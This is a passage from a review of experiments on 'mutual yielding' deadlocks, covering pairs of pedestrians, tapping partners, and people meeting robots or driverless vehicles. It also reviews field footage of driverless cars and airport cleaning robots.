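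The students made 57 false starts in 272 chances when they chose their own sides, and none when the experimenter assigned the sides. Each student had one chance in each of eight trials. Two students took part in each trial, so between 29 and 57 of the 136 free-choice trials (21% to 42%) had at least one false start. The students also took longer to get through the free zone when they had to choose.

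These figures probably overstate how often the pairs danced, and no pair ever touched. A false start meant moving toward one side by more than the walker's own normal sway, which was between 8 and 25 millimetres, and then passing on the other. A slight lean, corrected at once, was therefore enough. Honma and colleagues also included hesitation by one walker alone, as Siebinga points out.

In half of the trials, the students heard the ticks together and so walked in step. In the other half, one heard them a fifth of a second after the other. The students also started on either the same foot or different feet. Walking in step led to more false starts and longer delays, while neither the starting feet nor the length of the free zone had a reliable effect alone. But the students made the most false starts and had the longest delays when they walked in step, had started on different feet and had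 a free zone of 200 centimetres.

Which foot each walker steps with may matter because the two face opposite ways. If Ana steps with her right foot as Ben steps with his left, both feet are on the same side of the corridor and both bodies are already shifting that way, so Sato and colleagues expected more same-side avoidance. This fits with robotics research. According to *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction*, passing an oncoming pedestrian on the side opposite the pedestrian's landing foot reduces the risk of a collision. Honma and colleagues suggest that walking in step also disrupts people's predictions of each other, but they did not test this directly.

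The evidence for this special combination is much weaker than the evidence that assigned sides help. Each combination had only 17 trials, and the special combination's effect on false starts was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). For assigned sides, the difference between 57 false starts and none is hard to attribute to chance.

### Counting only shared hesitation

Sato and colleagues wanted a measure that requires two people to trigger it. They recruited 45 pairs in Germany and used sixteen cameras to track reflective markers on each person's suit. They analysed 44 pairs, leaving out one because of a loose marker. The volunteers walked along a centre line at their own pace, with no ticks or marked footprints, until they reached a free zone 20 or 80 centimetres long. Each pair did this 20 times at each length.

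The measure, called cross-recurrence, finds the moments at which two recordings match. It uses a grid with Ana's sideways position at each moment along one edge and Ben's along the other. The program puts a dot in a square if, at those two moments, the walkers were in nearly the same sideways position and moving in nearly the same way. A dot's distance from the diagonal shows how much later one walker did this than the other, so a dot on the diagonal means they did it simultaneously. Sato and colleagues kept only the dots within 150 milliseconds of the diagonal, from times when the walkers were moving to the same side and still risked a collision. They classed a trial as a mutual hesitation if any dots remained, and measured its severity by the share of the grid those dots filled.

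The measure depends on a tolerance for what counts as "nearly". To set it, the researchers ran extra trials in which screens showed the walkers which way to go, sending both to the same side half the time. They then chose the tolerance that best separated overlapping paths from the rest. With the finished measure, they found more hesitations than they had from the paths alone, partly because two people who slow down and stall together may never visibly turn.

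The pairs hesitated in 78 of 849 trials with the short zone (9.2%) and 70 of 844 with the longer one (8.3%). For young adults who meet exactly head-on in a laboratory, these base rates are better than Honma and colleagues' figure because there were more trials, people walked more naturally, and the hesitations counted had to involve both people.

| | Honma and colleagues | Sato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
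| Pairs analysed | 17 | 44 |
| Free-choice trials analysed | 136 | 1,693 |
| Length of free zone | 20 or 200 cm | 20 or 80 cm |
| Approach | Marked footprints, timed by ticks | Own pace along a line |
| What counted | One walker starts one way and passes on the other side | Both walkers move alike or stall, within 150 milliseconds |
| How often | 21% of each walker's chances | 8.7% of trials |

### More room, more trouble?

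The two experiments gave conflicting results on distance. Honma and colleagues found the most trouble at 200 centimetres, though only in combination with the other two conditions. They argue that extra distance gives people time to predict each other and get confused, whereas people without that time simply act. Sato and colleagues tried 140 and 200 centimetres in a pilot and dropped both because the walkers got past each other too easily.

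The results may differ because a longer approach encourages early leans but also leaves time to repair them. Honma and colleagues counted a lean even if the walker repaired it, so their figure would rise with distance, while a count of shared hesitation would fall. The ticks may matter too, since they fixed the rhythm of Honma's walkers until they reached the free zone, while Sato's could vary their pace. Applying both counts to the same walkers would help to settle the question.

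Sato and colleagues' main experiment provides little evidence about long distances. When one walker first moved clearly aside, the two were on average 74 centimetres apart in the short-zone trials and 117 centimetres apart in the others. At an ordinary pace of 1.3 metres per second each, they would have closed those gaps in 0.29 and 0.45 seconds. Unless they slowed down, they had less than the half-second that Siebinga allows for noticing a change in someone's movement, which may be why the two rates were so similar. Every pair also did the 80-centimetre trials first, so practice could have hidden a difference.

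### Following or choosing alike

The experiments also differ over timing. Honma and colleagues found that the two sideways movements in a false start were half a second apart on average, and took this as a sign that one person moved and the other was drawn along. Sato and colleagues looked for matches within 150 milliseconds, so they would have missed many such cases unless the movements overlapped later on. The two groups may have been counting partly different events.

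Whether Ben followed Ana depends on how fast he can react. Sato and colleagues took their reaction time of 150 milliseconds from research on how quickly people detect a change and adjust their steps. If that figure is right, Ben had ample time to see Ana move toward the windows and choose the doors instead, so when he moved toward the windows half a second after her, it was plausibly because her movement drew him along. If he needed the half-second that Siebinga assumes, he may have chosen the windows before her step could affect him, in which case they picked the same side by chance.

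The remedy would also differ, because a clear early move by Ana helps if Ben can use it but makes matters worse if he tends to copy it.

### What walkers read in each other

Sato and colleagues also looked for early signs of mutual hesitation in how the walkers turned their heads, shoulders and hips. The two walkers' heads were turned further apart in smooth trials than in trials with mutual hesitation. This difference appeared 0.43 seconds before avoidance began in the short zone and 0.31 seconds before in the longer one. Shoulders and hips differed only in the longer zone, shoulders in the last 0.13 seconds and hips in the last 0.09. Pairs who were still facing each other more directly just before one moved aside hesitated more, even after the researchers allowed for walking speed, entry timing, stepping foot and any sideways offset.

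The head turns may have been part of a sidestep already under way, rather than a cue that showed the other person which way to go. Sato and colleagues dated the start of avoidance from the moment someone was 22.7 centimetres off the line, and they acknowledge that this may have missed small early adjustments. Two people who have settled on different sides will turn their heads apart and pass smoothly, whether or not either has looked at the other's head. The relationship was also weak, since hesitation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in head angle over the last second. Sato and colleagues suggest hiding or altering the head of a virtual pedestrian to test whether it affects hesitation.

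An earlier experiment came closer to such a test. According to Sato and colleagues, Murakami and others (2022) had people approach head-on and avoid each other while using a phone or wearing sunglasses. The phone made their coordination worse, but the sunglasses did not. So people seem to need to anticipate each other's movements but can manage without seeing each other's eyes. Sunglasses leave the direction of the head visible, which fits the later finding. The phone's effect is harder to interpret, because a phone distracts the user from the other person and may also make the user's own movements harder to read.

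People do use gaze when they can see it. Siebinga describes an experiment by Nummenmaa and colleagues in which participants facing an animated pedestrian tended to look and go the opposite way from its gaze. Gaze may be one cue among several, so that losing it does little harm while the head and body are still in view.

### From a marked lane to a pavement

None of these rates applies directly to the street. Honma's students were between 20 and 23, and Sato's volunteers averaged 22. Both experiments put the two walkers on the same line, which removes the small offset that was enough to prevent dances in Siebinga's simulation. People on a pavement can usually start adjusting much earlier, but they may also be carrying shopping or reading a message, so the street rate may not always be lower.

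Each participant in Sato's main experiment also met the same partner 40 times. The pairs could have settled into roles, with one person habitually going first, although hesitation did not clearly rise or fall over the trials.

Recordings of ordinary pedestrians avoid these problems, but they have to capture the right event. In *Physics-based modeling and data representation of pedestrian pairwise interactions*, Corbetta, Meeusen and colleagues (2018) took about five million tracks from six months in Eindhoven railway station and picked out tens of thousands of encounters in which two people walked in opposite directions with nobody else involved. Bumps were rare, but dances may not have been, since Honma's students made 57 false starts without touching once.

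Customs may also differ from place to place. Honma and colleagues note that they did not examine the effect of the habit of walking or driving on one side, and all of Sato's volunteers lived where traffic keeps right. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) found that people slow down a lot mainly when someone is almost directly ahead, which is also when they have to choose a side. They slightly preferred the right when the other person was standing still and preferred it much more strongly when both were walking. A purely bodily habit should be about as strong in both cases, so the difference suggests that people rely more on a convention when the other person is also choosing.

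### Tapping in time

In a tapping task, Ana and Ben know which way to correct. If Ben taps 20 milliseconds late, Ana can wait a little before her next tap and Ben can hurry his. This is the same as the handbook problem, except that a new error arises at every beat.

*Follow you, follow me* (2010) reports an experiment in which pairs of people tried to tap a given beat while synchronising with sounds from each other or from a computer. When both could hear each other, no leader emerged and both kept adjusting, so the intervals between their taps changed in opposite directions from one tap to the next. The paper's term for such partners is "hyper-followers". They still kept time with each other as well as they did with a steady computer that didn't respond to them. They did worse when the other party was both irregular and unresponsive.

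The swings don't necessarily mean that the pairs were overcorrecting. If Ana and Ben each remove half of his 20-millisecond delay, her next interval is 10 milliseconds longer than the beat and his is 10 milliseconds shorter, and they tap together again. Van der Steen and Keller (2013), in *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*, give 0.2 to 0.8 as the typical range of correction gains in people. Two people within that range have a combined gain of 0.4 to 1.6, which is below the limit of 2, although pairs above 1 would overshoot before settling.

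Repp and Keller (2008), in *Sensorimotor synchronization with adaptively timed sequences*, replaced one partner with a computer to see how people respond when a partner corrects more or less. Six musically trained people, including Repp, tapped along with the computer's tones. In one experiment, the computer shifted each tone toward the person's expected tap by a fraction of the last gap between tap and tone. This fraction, the computer's gain, ranged from 0 to 1. The people's gain stayed at about 0.4 throughout. Their timing was steadiest when the computer's gain was about 0.44, for a total just under 0.9. In the simple theory, the best total is 1, but random delays in moving a finger lower it a little.

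When the computer corrected more than that, the people did not compensate by correcting less. The gaps began to alternate between early and late, but the pair stayed together because the two gains still added up to well below 2. In another experiment, where the computer also adjusted its tempo, people seem to have reduced their gain somewhat.

When the computer worked against them by moving its tones away from their taps, participants in Repp and Keller's experiments raised their gain to as much as 1 and managed to stay in time. This is sensible with an uncooperative partner, but it could backfire if two people each mistook the other for uncooperative. If both raised their gains to 1, their sum would reach the limit of 2 and the pair would never settle. The experiments could not test this because one side was always a computer with fixed settings.

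Two of the six people had a different problem when the computer could change its tempo. Repp and Keller had asked everyone to keep to the starting tempo, but these two either disregarded the instruction or had not understood it. They stayed in time with the tones while the tempo drifted, mostly slower. They and the computer were following each other, so neither held the starting tempo. Good agreement between two partners can therefore hide that both are drifting from their original goal.

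### Do pairs need a leader?

Some pairs develop roles when they tap together. *Preceding and trailing role-taking in dyad synchronization using finger tapping* found that in many trials one person consistently tapped ahead of the other. The person ahead adjusted their timing to their partner's more than the person behind did.

Fixed roles can work about as well as mutual adjustment. In one experiment in *Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination*, leaders received no information about their followers and did not adapt to them. The followers changed their speed and cut corners to keep up. The researchers found no difference in average timing between this experiment and one with mutual adjustment, although a further analysis did not provide strong evidence that the two arrangements were equally good. A leader who does not respond is predictable, which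 makes the follower's job easier.

Differences between partners matter more when the task is to avoid each other. Neuroscience News' *Study Explains How People Avoid Bumping Into Each Other* describes an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which pairs had to keep objects on a screen from colliding. The pairs fell into an asymmetric pattern essential to their success, with one person's movement lagging behind the other's. Nobody had to assign these roles, because the two people already differed in how their movements depended on their partner's, and the researchers traced the pattern to this difference.

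## Experiments with a person facing a robot or an automated vehicle

Strangers who meet in a corridor often share a habit, such as keeping to one side, but a person can't assume that a robot has one. In *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* (2025), Yamauchi, Tamura and colleagues studied what people do when a wheeled robot drives straight at them. Sixteen students in Japan walked toward a goal five metres away while the robot approached at half a metre per second from one of five directions, including head-on. The robot never gave way, so the students had to choose a side.

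When the robot came head-on, the students went right 43% of the time on average, though individuals differed widely. Japan drives on the left, so if the students had carried over a habit from traffic, they should have clearly preferred the left instead of splitting almost evenly. Yamauchi and colleagues compare their result with a virtual-reality experiment by Souza Silva and others, in which people went right 75% of the time to avoid a virtual person but only 55% of the time to avoid a cylinder. The students seem to have treated the robot more like the cylinder.

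A robot that always expected these students to go left would have been wrong 43% of the time. Learning each person's habit would help, but *Robust Algorithms for Mobile Robots to Learn Human Preferred Movement*, a paper on hallway encounters, points out that people may not choose consistently, so no algorithm can be right every time.

The students turned their waists toward the side they were about to take roughly 0.3 seconds before moving right and 0.65 seconds before moving left. These lead times depend partly on the thresholds, since Yamauchi and colleagues counted a turn once the waist had rotated 13.6 degrees and a sidestep once the person had moved a quarter of a metre sideways. Like the head turns that Sato and colleagues measured in pairs of walkers, the waist turn may already be part of the sidestep. This matters less for a robot, which only has to detect which side the person is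 taking in time to take the other.

In a second experiment, with 19 students, the robot in some trials waited for a small, medium or large turn of the student's waist and used it to choose which side to move to. In other trials it moved aside as soon as the trial began, drove straight on, or stopped when the student's waist turned. The students were most comfortable when it moved aside at once, before it had any information about them, perhaps partly because they could then walk straight to their goal. They rated those trials 6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.7 when it responded to a small waist turn, 3.6 when it stopped and 2.8 when it drove on.

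The students often misread the robot's yield when it stopped for them. In 61% of responses about these trials, they reported that the robot made no avoiding movement.

The waist is also harder to read outside the laboratory. In a third experiment, the robot misjudged the person's side in 4% of trials when the person wore a motion tracker and in 15% when the robot relied on its own camera. There were no collisions, but a wrong guess can send the robot to the same side as the person and start a reciprocal dance.

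### Giving way when placed to go first

When two people's paths cross at right angles, the one slightly ahead usually passes in front. Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, tested whether this holds with a robot. Seven volunteers walked across a gymnasium while a robot drove across their path at a steady 1.4 metres per second without reacting to them.

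In 70 of 243 trials (29%), the volunteers were on course to pass first but gave way. That was 40% of the trials in which they started ahead. They never went first when they were on course to pass second. Vassallo and colleagues attribute this to a sense of danger, since the volunteers did not know how the robot worked and it looked heavy enough to hurt their legs. The researchers also foresaw that if a cooperative robot adjusts to let a person pass first while the person adjusts to let it pass, the two adjustments could cancel out.

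Their follow-up, *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot* (2018), used a robot that followed the human rule, steering to pass behind the walker if the walker was ahead and in front if the robot was ahead. Ten volunteers kept the original order in 91% of 279 trials. When they started ahead, they gave up the lead only 13% of the time.

The robot's behaviour probably contributed to the drop, but the instructions also changed. The first group expected a moving "obstacle", while the second knew that a robot might adapt its path to theirs. The experiments also differed in their participants and in their mix of close and easy crossings.

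In 22 trials of the second experiment, the walker gave way although the robot was already set to pass behind. Both were yielding, but no deadlock followed, because the robot yielded by changing its path and kept moving. But they passed closer together, with a typical gap of 0.71 metres instead of about 1.1. The robot was also helped by a motion-capture system that measured the walker's position so precisely that there was never an exact tie. Ordinary sensors might not be able to detect who was ahead in the closest cases, where that information matters most.

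### Making indecision unstable

Sometimes a robot has neither a cue nor a rule. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, designed a robot that still commits to a side. The equation resembles AVOCADO's, but the changing quantity, z, is the robot's leaning, positive for left and negative for right:

dz/dt = −d·z + u·tanh(α·z + γ·h + b).

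The first term pulls the leaning back to neutral. The second pushes it toward one side, depending on the existing leaning (weighted by α), the person's heading h (weighted by γ) and any built-in bias b. As in AVOCADO, the robot's attention u strengthens this push as the person gets closer. A separate steering rule turns the robot further from its direct path as the leaning gets stronger, up to a maximum angle.

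Suppose that a person walks straight at a robot with no bias, so h and b are both zero. For a small leaning, tanh(α·z) is nearly α·z, and the equation reduces to

dz/dt = (α·u − d)·z.

If attention is below d/α, any small leaning fades and the robot keeps going straight. Above that value, the leaning grows, even if it started as a trace of sensor noise. In the head-on trials d was 0.5 and α was 0.1, so the critical value was 5. With attention at 4, a small leaning halves about every seven seconds, but with attention at 15 it doubles every 0.7 seconds.

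Mathematically, this is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one stable state is replaced by two. A robot already committed to the right therefore keeps going right despite a mild bias to the left, so small changes don't make it switch back and forth.

In the trials, the robot and a person started 6.1 metres apart and moved toward each other. The robot was biased to the left, to the right or not at all, and the researchers asked the person to walk straight, bear left or bear right. They ran each of the nine combinations ten times, five with a maximum steering angle of 45 degrees and five with 30. When the person's direction conflicted with the robot's bias, the robot began to turn the wrong way but quickly changed sides. According to the equation, a heading about 9.5 degrees off the direct line was enough to outweigh the bias.

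The hardest case was an unbiased robot facing a person who walked straight ahead as if unaware of it. The robot always chose a side, going left about as often as right, but it took longest to commit in this case. In general, it passed closest to people who made no room for it. The wider steering angle usually left more space, though it made little difference in this case, and it lengthened the path by at least 4% on average. The mathematics guarantees that the robot will choose a side, but not that it will choose early enough or turn far enough to avoid a collision.

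In these trials, the person and the robot were very unlikely to keep sidestepping into each other's way, because the researchers had told the person which way to walk. The trials show that the robot can resolve its own indecision and adapt to someone with a settled direction. A person who keeps changing sides in response to the robot would be a harder test.

### Making a yield readable

At a doorway, a robot that yields has to make clear that it is yielding. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, showed 102 people online silent videos of a robot approaching a doorway that the viewer also wanted to enter. The robot yielded in every test video, using one of five cues:

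| Cue | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Stop | Stopped abruptly at the edge of the doorway |
| Decelerate | Slowed over the last metre, then stopped |
| Retreat | Stopped abruptly, then backed up 10 cm |
| Tilt | Stopped, then turned 40 degrees away from the doorway |
| Nudge | Stopped, then turned toward the doorway and back, twice |

The viewers said who should go in first, without knowing that every cue meant yielding. They read the retreat correctly 85% of the time, more often than any other cue, and the stop and the nudge 75%. They also rated the retreat easier to understand than the stop, the deceleration or the tilt. If people at a real doorway acted on their answers, a quarter would wait for a robot that had stopped to let them go first, and 15% would wait for one that had retreated.

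The retreat may have had an advantage because a robot about to go through the door has no reason to back away from it. A bare stop is as ambiguous here as it was for the airport passengers whom Brown and colleagues filmed. The researchers modelled the nudge on a person waving someone through. Viewers misread it a quarter of the time but had the second-highest confidence in their answers. Someone who misreads the nudge and confidently waits may be slower to notice the mistake.

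These percentages probably overstate how well each of the five cues works. Apart from an introductory clip, every video showed a robot that yielded, so a viewer who always answered "me first" would have got everything right. The study therefore compares the cues with one another but doesn't show how well people can tell a robot that yields from one that doesn't. The viewers also couldn't step forward to see how the robot responded.

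Hetherington and colleagues review other experiments that support the same conclusion. At a narrow passage, people found a robot easier to understand when it moved aside than when it stopped in advance. Pedestrians at a crossing decided sooner that an automated vehicle was yielding when it braked early and smoothly. In both cases, the machine's movement gave people more information than a stop alone.

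Roboticists call a robot's behaviour legible if a person can accurately and confidently infer from it what the robot will do next and what it is trying to achieve. In their 2013 paper *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguish this from predictability. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. Suppose a robot is going to pass Ana on the window side. A gentle curve that just clears her is predictable to someone who knows the plan. An early, exaggerated turn toward the windows makes the path longer and might look odd to that person, but it lets Ana work out the plan sooner.

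Lo, Fernandez and Stone (2017), in *Iterative Human-Aware Mobile Robot Navigation*, propose that robots copy the early signals people give, such as speeding up and turning away to pass in front. A legible move can keep the other party from misreading a yield but, like an announcement, it can't settle a conflict if both parties signal incompatible moves at once.

### Two ways to turn a table

When a person and a robot carry a table together, neither can walk round the other. Suppose they have to turn it to get it through a door, and the person tries to turn it clockwise while the robot tries to turn it counter-clockwise. The table stays where it is until one of them gives in. The robot could always follow the person, but the robot's direction may be better. If it never follows the person, the person may lose trust in it.

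*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, addresses this with the bounded-memory adaptation model. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains that the model treats each direction of turning as a "mode". The person watches which mode the robot follows, considering only its last few moves. If the robot's mode differs from the person's, the person may switch to it at the next step, and the probability of switching is the person's adaptability.

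The robot can see the table but not the person's adaptability, which it has to estimate from what the person does. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the robot starts by treating every adaptability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then expects a 1/2 chance that the person will switch, and this estimate falls to 1/3 after one refusal and 1/4 after two. Suppose also that the robot's way would save 3.5 seconds and each step of disagreement takes one second. Insisting for another step is worthwhile only if the chance of a switch is above 1/3.5, or about 0.29, so the robot insists twice and gives in after the second refusal.

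In the example, when the robot gives in, there is a one-in-four chance that the person switches at the same step. They would then have swapped directions and would still disagree. If this kept happening, they would oscillate like Ana and Ben swapping writing styles. A robot could avoid this by announcing that it was about to follow, or by waiting one step to see whether the person had switched.

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* reports an experiment with 69 people. Participants were more likely to adopt the robot's strategy when the robot used the bounded-memory model than when it used cross-training, a method that fits the robot to the person's preference. The statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.036). *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises the wider programme, which also covered walking near robots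 and sharing control of them. Teams performed better when both sides could adapt than when only the robot did, and people trusted the robot about equally in both cases.

The improvement came from people who were willing to change, so it depends on the robot recognising those who aren't. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025) use a related rule for a robot and a person carrying an object together. The robot can lead, but it switches to following if the person's preferred path conflicts with its plan and a running measure of the person's stubbornness passes a threshold. Twenty people took part in a study to validate the approach, but the evidence that it improves performance comes from simulations.

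### Playing chicken with a vehicle

An automated vehicle that stops for everyone may face people who do not intend to yield. *A kinematic model generates non circular human proxemics zones* describes how such a vehicle could yield indefinitely to a stream of pedestrians. Sequential Chicken, a game that Fox and others introduced in 2018, instead models a vehicle that occasionally does not yield.

A pedestrian and a vehicle approach the point where their paths cross, each along a line of squares. On every turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square or two. They can't swerve, stop completely or signal. Slowing down causes delay, but if both are in the squares around the crossing point at the same time, both receive a large penalty. The penalty is measured in seconds, as the delay that would be equally bad.

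Working backward from the crossing point gives the best strategy at every position. When the two are level, each should choose at random, with a chance of yielding that starts low and rises toward one half as they near the crossing point. If only one slows, the tie is broken and neither has a reason to slow after that. If both slow on the same turn, they lose time and are still level.

A simpler game, invented here for illustration, shows how the penalty affects waiting. Two players in equal positions each choose to go or wait. A player who waits loses one second, and a player who goes alone loses nothing. If both go, each loses a penalty of C seconds. If both wait, they play again. Let p be the chance that each player goes and V each player's average loss over the whole game. A player who goes loses pC seconds on average, and one who waits loses 1 + (1 − p)V. In the mixed equilibrium both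 of these losses equal V, so p = 1/√C and V = √C.

| Penalty, in seconds | Each goes, per turn | Both wait, per turn | Encounters ending in a collision | Average loss, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 18% | 41% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 81% | 5% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 1,000 |

Players who strongly want to avoid a collision rarely collide, but they spend nearly all their time waiting for each other. If one player never goes, the other does best by always going.

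*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who made 20 crossings each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a person on board could cut the power at any time. The pedestrians had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them about as much. The vehicle kept to its path and chose between full and half speed every half-second, using a penalty of 100 seconds. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to make close contests more likely.

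Pedestrians had rarely yielded when they were four metres from the crossing point, but almost always had yielded by the time they reached it. The model reproduced the shape of this rise. It fitted best with a collision penalty of only 3 seconds, although the penalty for a real collision should be millions of seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the slow speeds and the person on board made a collision seem harmless, and that the pedestrians were mainly avoiding an uncomfortably close pass. If they were, designers might be able to make a vehicle that discourages people from pushing ahead but puts them in no real danger of being hit.

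The model fitted less well at close range. Within a metre of the crossing point, pedestrians still in contention nearly always yielded, while the model predicted that they would yield about half the time. The fit also assumes that both sides play optimally with the same penalty, but the vehicle used a penalty 33 times larger than the one fitted to the pedestrians. The results support a gradual rise in yielding, but they are weaker evidence that people were playing the game's equilibrium.

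### Do people exploit machines that always yield?

Soni and Fox argue that pedestrians quickly learn to push in front of a vehicle that always stops. Their experiment did not test this, because the vehicle never followed such a rule. The nearest evidence comes from three emergency stops made by the operator on board. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator deliberately and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. They were exploiting a guarantee that someone would stop the vehicle, which is close to the behavior Soni and Fox describe, but they were only three people in a very safe setting.

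In a pilot with six people, Lo and colleagues noticed that some assumed a robot had no interests of its own and would always give way. Others avoided it, pushed ahead, or changed their plans when it did something unexpected. The groups were informal, and six people are too few to show how common each response is. Unlike those who expected the robot to yield, Vassallo's volunteers often gave way to a robot when they could have gone first, but that robot moved at walking speed and never yielded.

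To test properly whether people become bolder with a vehicle that always stops, an experiment would have the same people cross many times in front of that vehicle and one that sometimes proceeds. Even if they did become bolder, this would not be a mutual yielding failure, since only the vehicle would be yielding. But occasionally refusing to yield could help with both boldness and mutual yielding, because it discourages people from pushing in and breaks ties with people who are waiting. It also raises a question of fairness, because in a version of Sequential Chicken for unequal players, the stronger player yields less while the weaker one yields as often as before, so the car gains priority over the pedestrian.

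### Adjusting to people or being predictable

One design approach is to make robots adjust as people do. Among these experiments, the strongest support for it is that Vassallo's volunteers usually kept their place when the robot followed human rules. However, imitating people isn't enough to make a robot comfortable to be around. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, tested two navigation programs derived from models of pedestrians, and people found both less comfortable than a robot under remote control. The participants' ratings suggested that this was because the programs moved the robot less smoothly.

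The other approach is to make robots easy to predict, even if they adjust less. In *Be a Robot! Robot Navigation Patterns in a Path Crossing Scenario*, participants steered a robot across a person's path to show how they expected it to move. They preferred to drive straight toward the goal and stop if a collision seemed likely.

Two findings that Yamauchi and colleagues cite seem to conflict in the same way. Kamezaki found that people preferred mutual concession to one party yielding completely, while Neggers and others found that people were more comfortable with robots that kept straight or stopped than with robots that changed direction. But Neggers's robots crossed people's paths at right angles, where a robot that holds its course is soon out of the way and a person can let it pass by slowing slightly. In Yamauchi's head-on encounters, a robot that held its course left the person to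 do all the avoiding, and people were least comfortable with it.

Kamezaki's finding is about how the parties share the effort, while Neggers's is about how the robot moves. A robot on a crossing path could concede by slowing early without changing course, which would be consistent with both findings. People like mutual concession, but it isn't necessarily the safest way to prevent a stall, because both parties may concede at once.

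When a robot settles on a course may matter more than whether it first adjusts to the person. Vassallo's second robot took the walker's position into account, chose its role about two metres before the crossing point and then kept to it. Cathcart's robot responded to the person's heading while its own preference was weak, and became harder to influence as it committed. The students in Yamauchi's experiment were happiest with a robot that moved aside at once. All three robots gave people a settled course to respond to.

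In the doctoral thesis *Perceived Appropriateness* (2025), Zhou studied how a robot should correct itself after behaving inappropriately in a narrow space. People strongly preferred it to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. Moving aside first may be less ambiguous than simply stopping, because a robot at the edge of a corridor visibly leaves the rest free.

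## Observations of robots and driverless cars in public

Unlike laboratory volunteers, who knew they were in an experiment, people who meet a driverless car in the street have usually had no instructions, and the best record of the encounter is often a video by a passenger or bystander. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied such videos closely in *The Halting problem* (2023). According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed from the back seat while testing the cars.

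The title borrows a term from computing, where the halting problem is the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. The unrelated traffic problem arises when a self-driving car stops on the road and the people around it can't tell whether it is giving way to them, waiting for someone else, or stuck.

### A family at the kerb

One of the videos shows a family of four waiting to cross a residential street in the United States, at a spot with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. The family then start to walk across. The car moves off too, and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat rolls down the window and yells, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

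The family and the car were deadlocked for those 11 seconds. The family had waved the car on, and the car had stopped for them, or at least appeared to have. Either order would have suited everyone. Then both stopped waiting at almost the same moment, like two people at a doorway who each step forward because the other is standing still.

Brown blames the car's inability to understand signals, and a driver who understood the wave would have gone. But the car could also have avoided the second part of the problem without reading any gestures, by staying stopped once the family stepped into the road. The video can't show why it moved off when it did. Perhaps the software had classified the family as standing still and not intending to cross, which would have been a reasonable guess after 11 seconds but was wrong once they stepped out.

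The 2023 videos also show this happening between cars, as Brown and colleagues note in their later airport study. The trigger can be as minor as a driver who is slow to enter a four-way stop or a traffic cone slightly out of place, both of which Brown mentions in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*. Only the first could be mutual yielding, because a cone doesn't yield. Human drivers clear up such misunderstandings with a gesture, the horn or a glance, but Brown wrote in 2024 that driverless cars could do none of these.

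### Cleaning robots at an airport

For the airport study, the researchers themselves filmed six hours of two models of cleaning robot, a chest-high Nilfisk Liberty SC60 and a hip-high Ecobot 40, which between them cleaned three public areas. They studied 40 clips, each ten seconds to three minutes long. They chose some because something had gone wrong and others because the encounter was unusually smooth or typical. They transcribed 22 shorter clips moment by moment.

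One clip shows the robot that halted in front of the couple and the mother with a child. Brown and colleagues think the robot would probably have cleared the passengers' path before they arrived if it had kept going, so the stop seems to have created the conflict.

In another clip, people make room for a robot, but it doesn't use the space. Three people are queuing at a café, and the robot heads for the small gap between the first two. The man at the front steps forward and the two women behind him step back. The robot stops anyway and wiggles slightly from side to side. After a second or two, the second person moves again to widen the gap. The robot's steering wheel spins fully to the right, then fully to the left. The robot then turns left and goes round the queue, and the third person has to get out of its way.

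The recording fits two explanations. The planner may have calculated that the gap was too narrow even after the people widened it, in which case only the people were yielding and the robot was frozen. Or each step the people took to help may have changed the scene and made the robot restart its planning. Their help would then have prolonged the stall, which is close to a mutual yielding failure.

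According to Stockholm University's account of the research, Pelikan's general advice is that a machine should detect when people are making space for it and accelerate quickly into that space. This would not have helped the robot at the café, which needed to recognise a queue and stay out of it, because the gap led only to the counter and the people around it.

A third clip shows a robot freezing without any mutual yielding. The robot was sweeping near a closed gate when a plane began to unload, and it got stuck behind a luggage trolley with passengers streaming round it. Nobody was waiting for the robot, but it couldn't get out, and a cleaning supervisor had to drive it away.

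Most of the delays at the airport were short, and the robots mostly avoided collisions. This was partly because the cleaners took over the controls when a robot got too close to people and preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter.

### What a recording leaves out

Video is good evidence about timing because anyone can replay it. The clip of the family shows how long the car waited, and their jump back makes it clear that they had misread the car.

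This footage is poor evidence of how often people and machines get stuck yielding to each other. People post clips because they are funny or alarming. The airport researchers could choose from all six hours of their footage, but they were looking for problems designers could learn from, and they describe their examples as revealing edge cases. They also walked beside the robots with cameras and signs, which may have made passengers take more notice.

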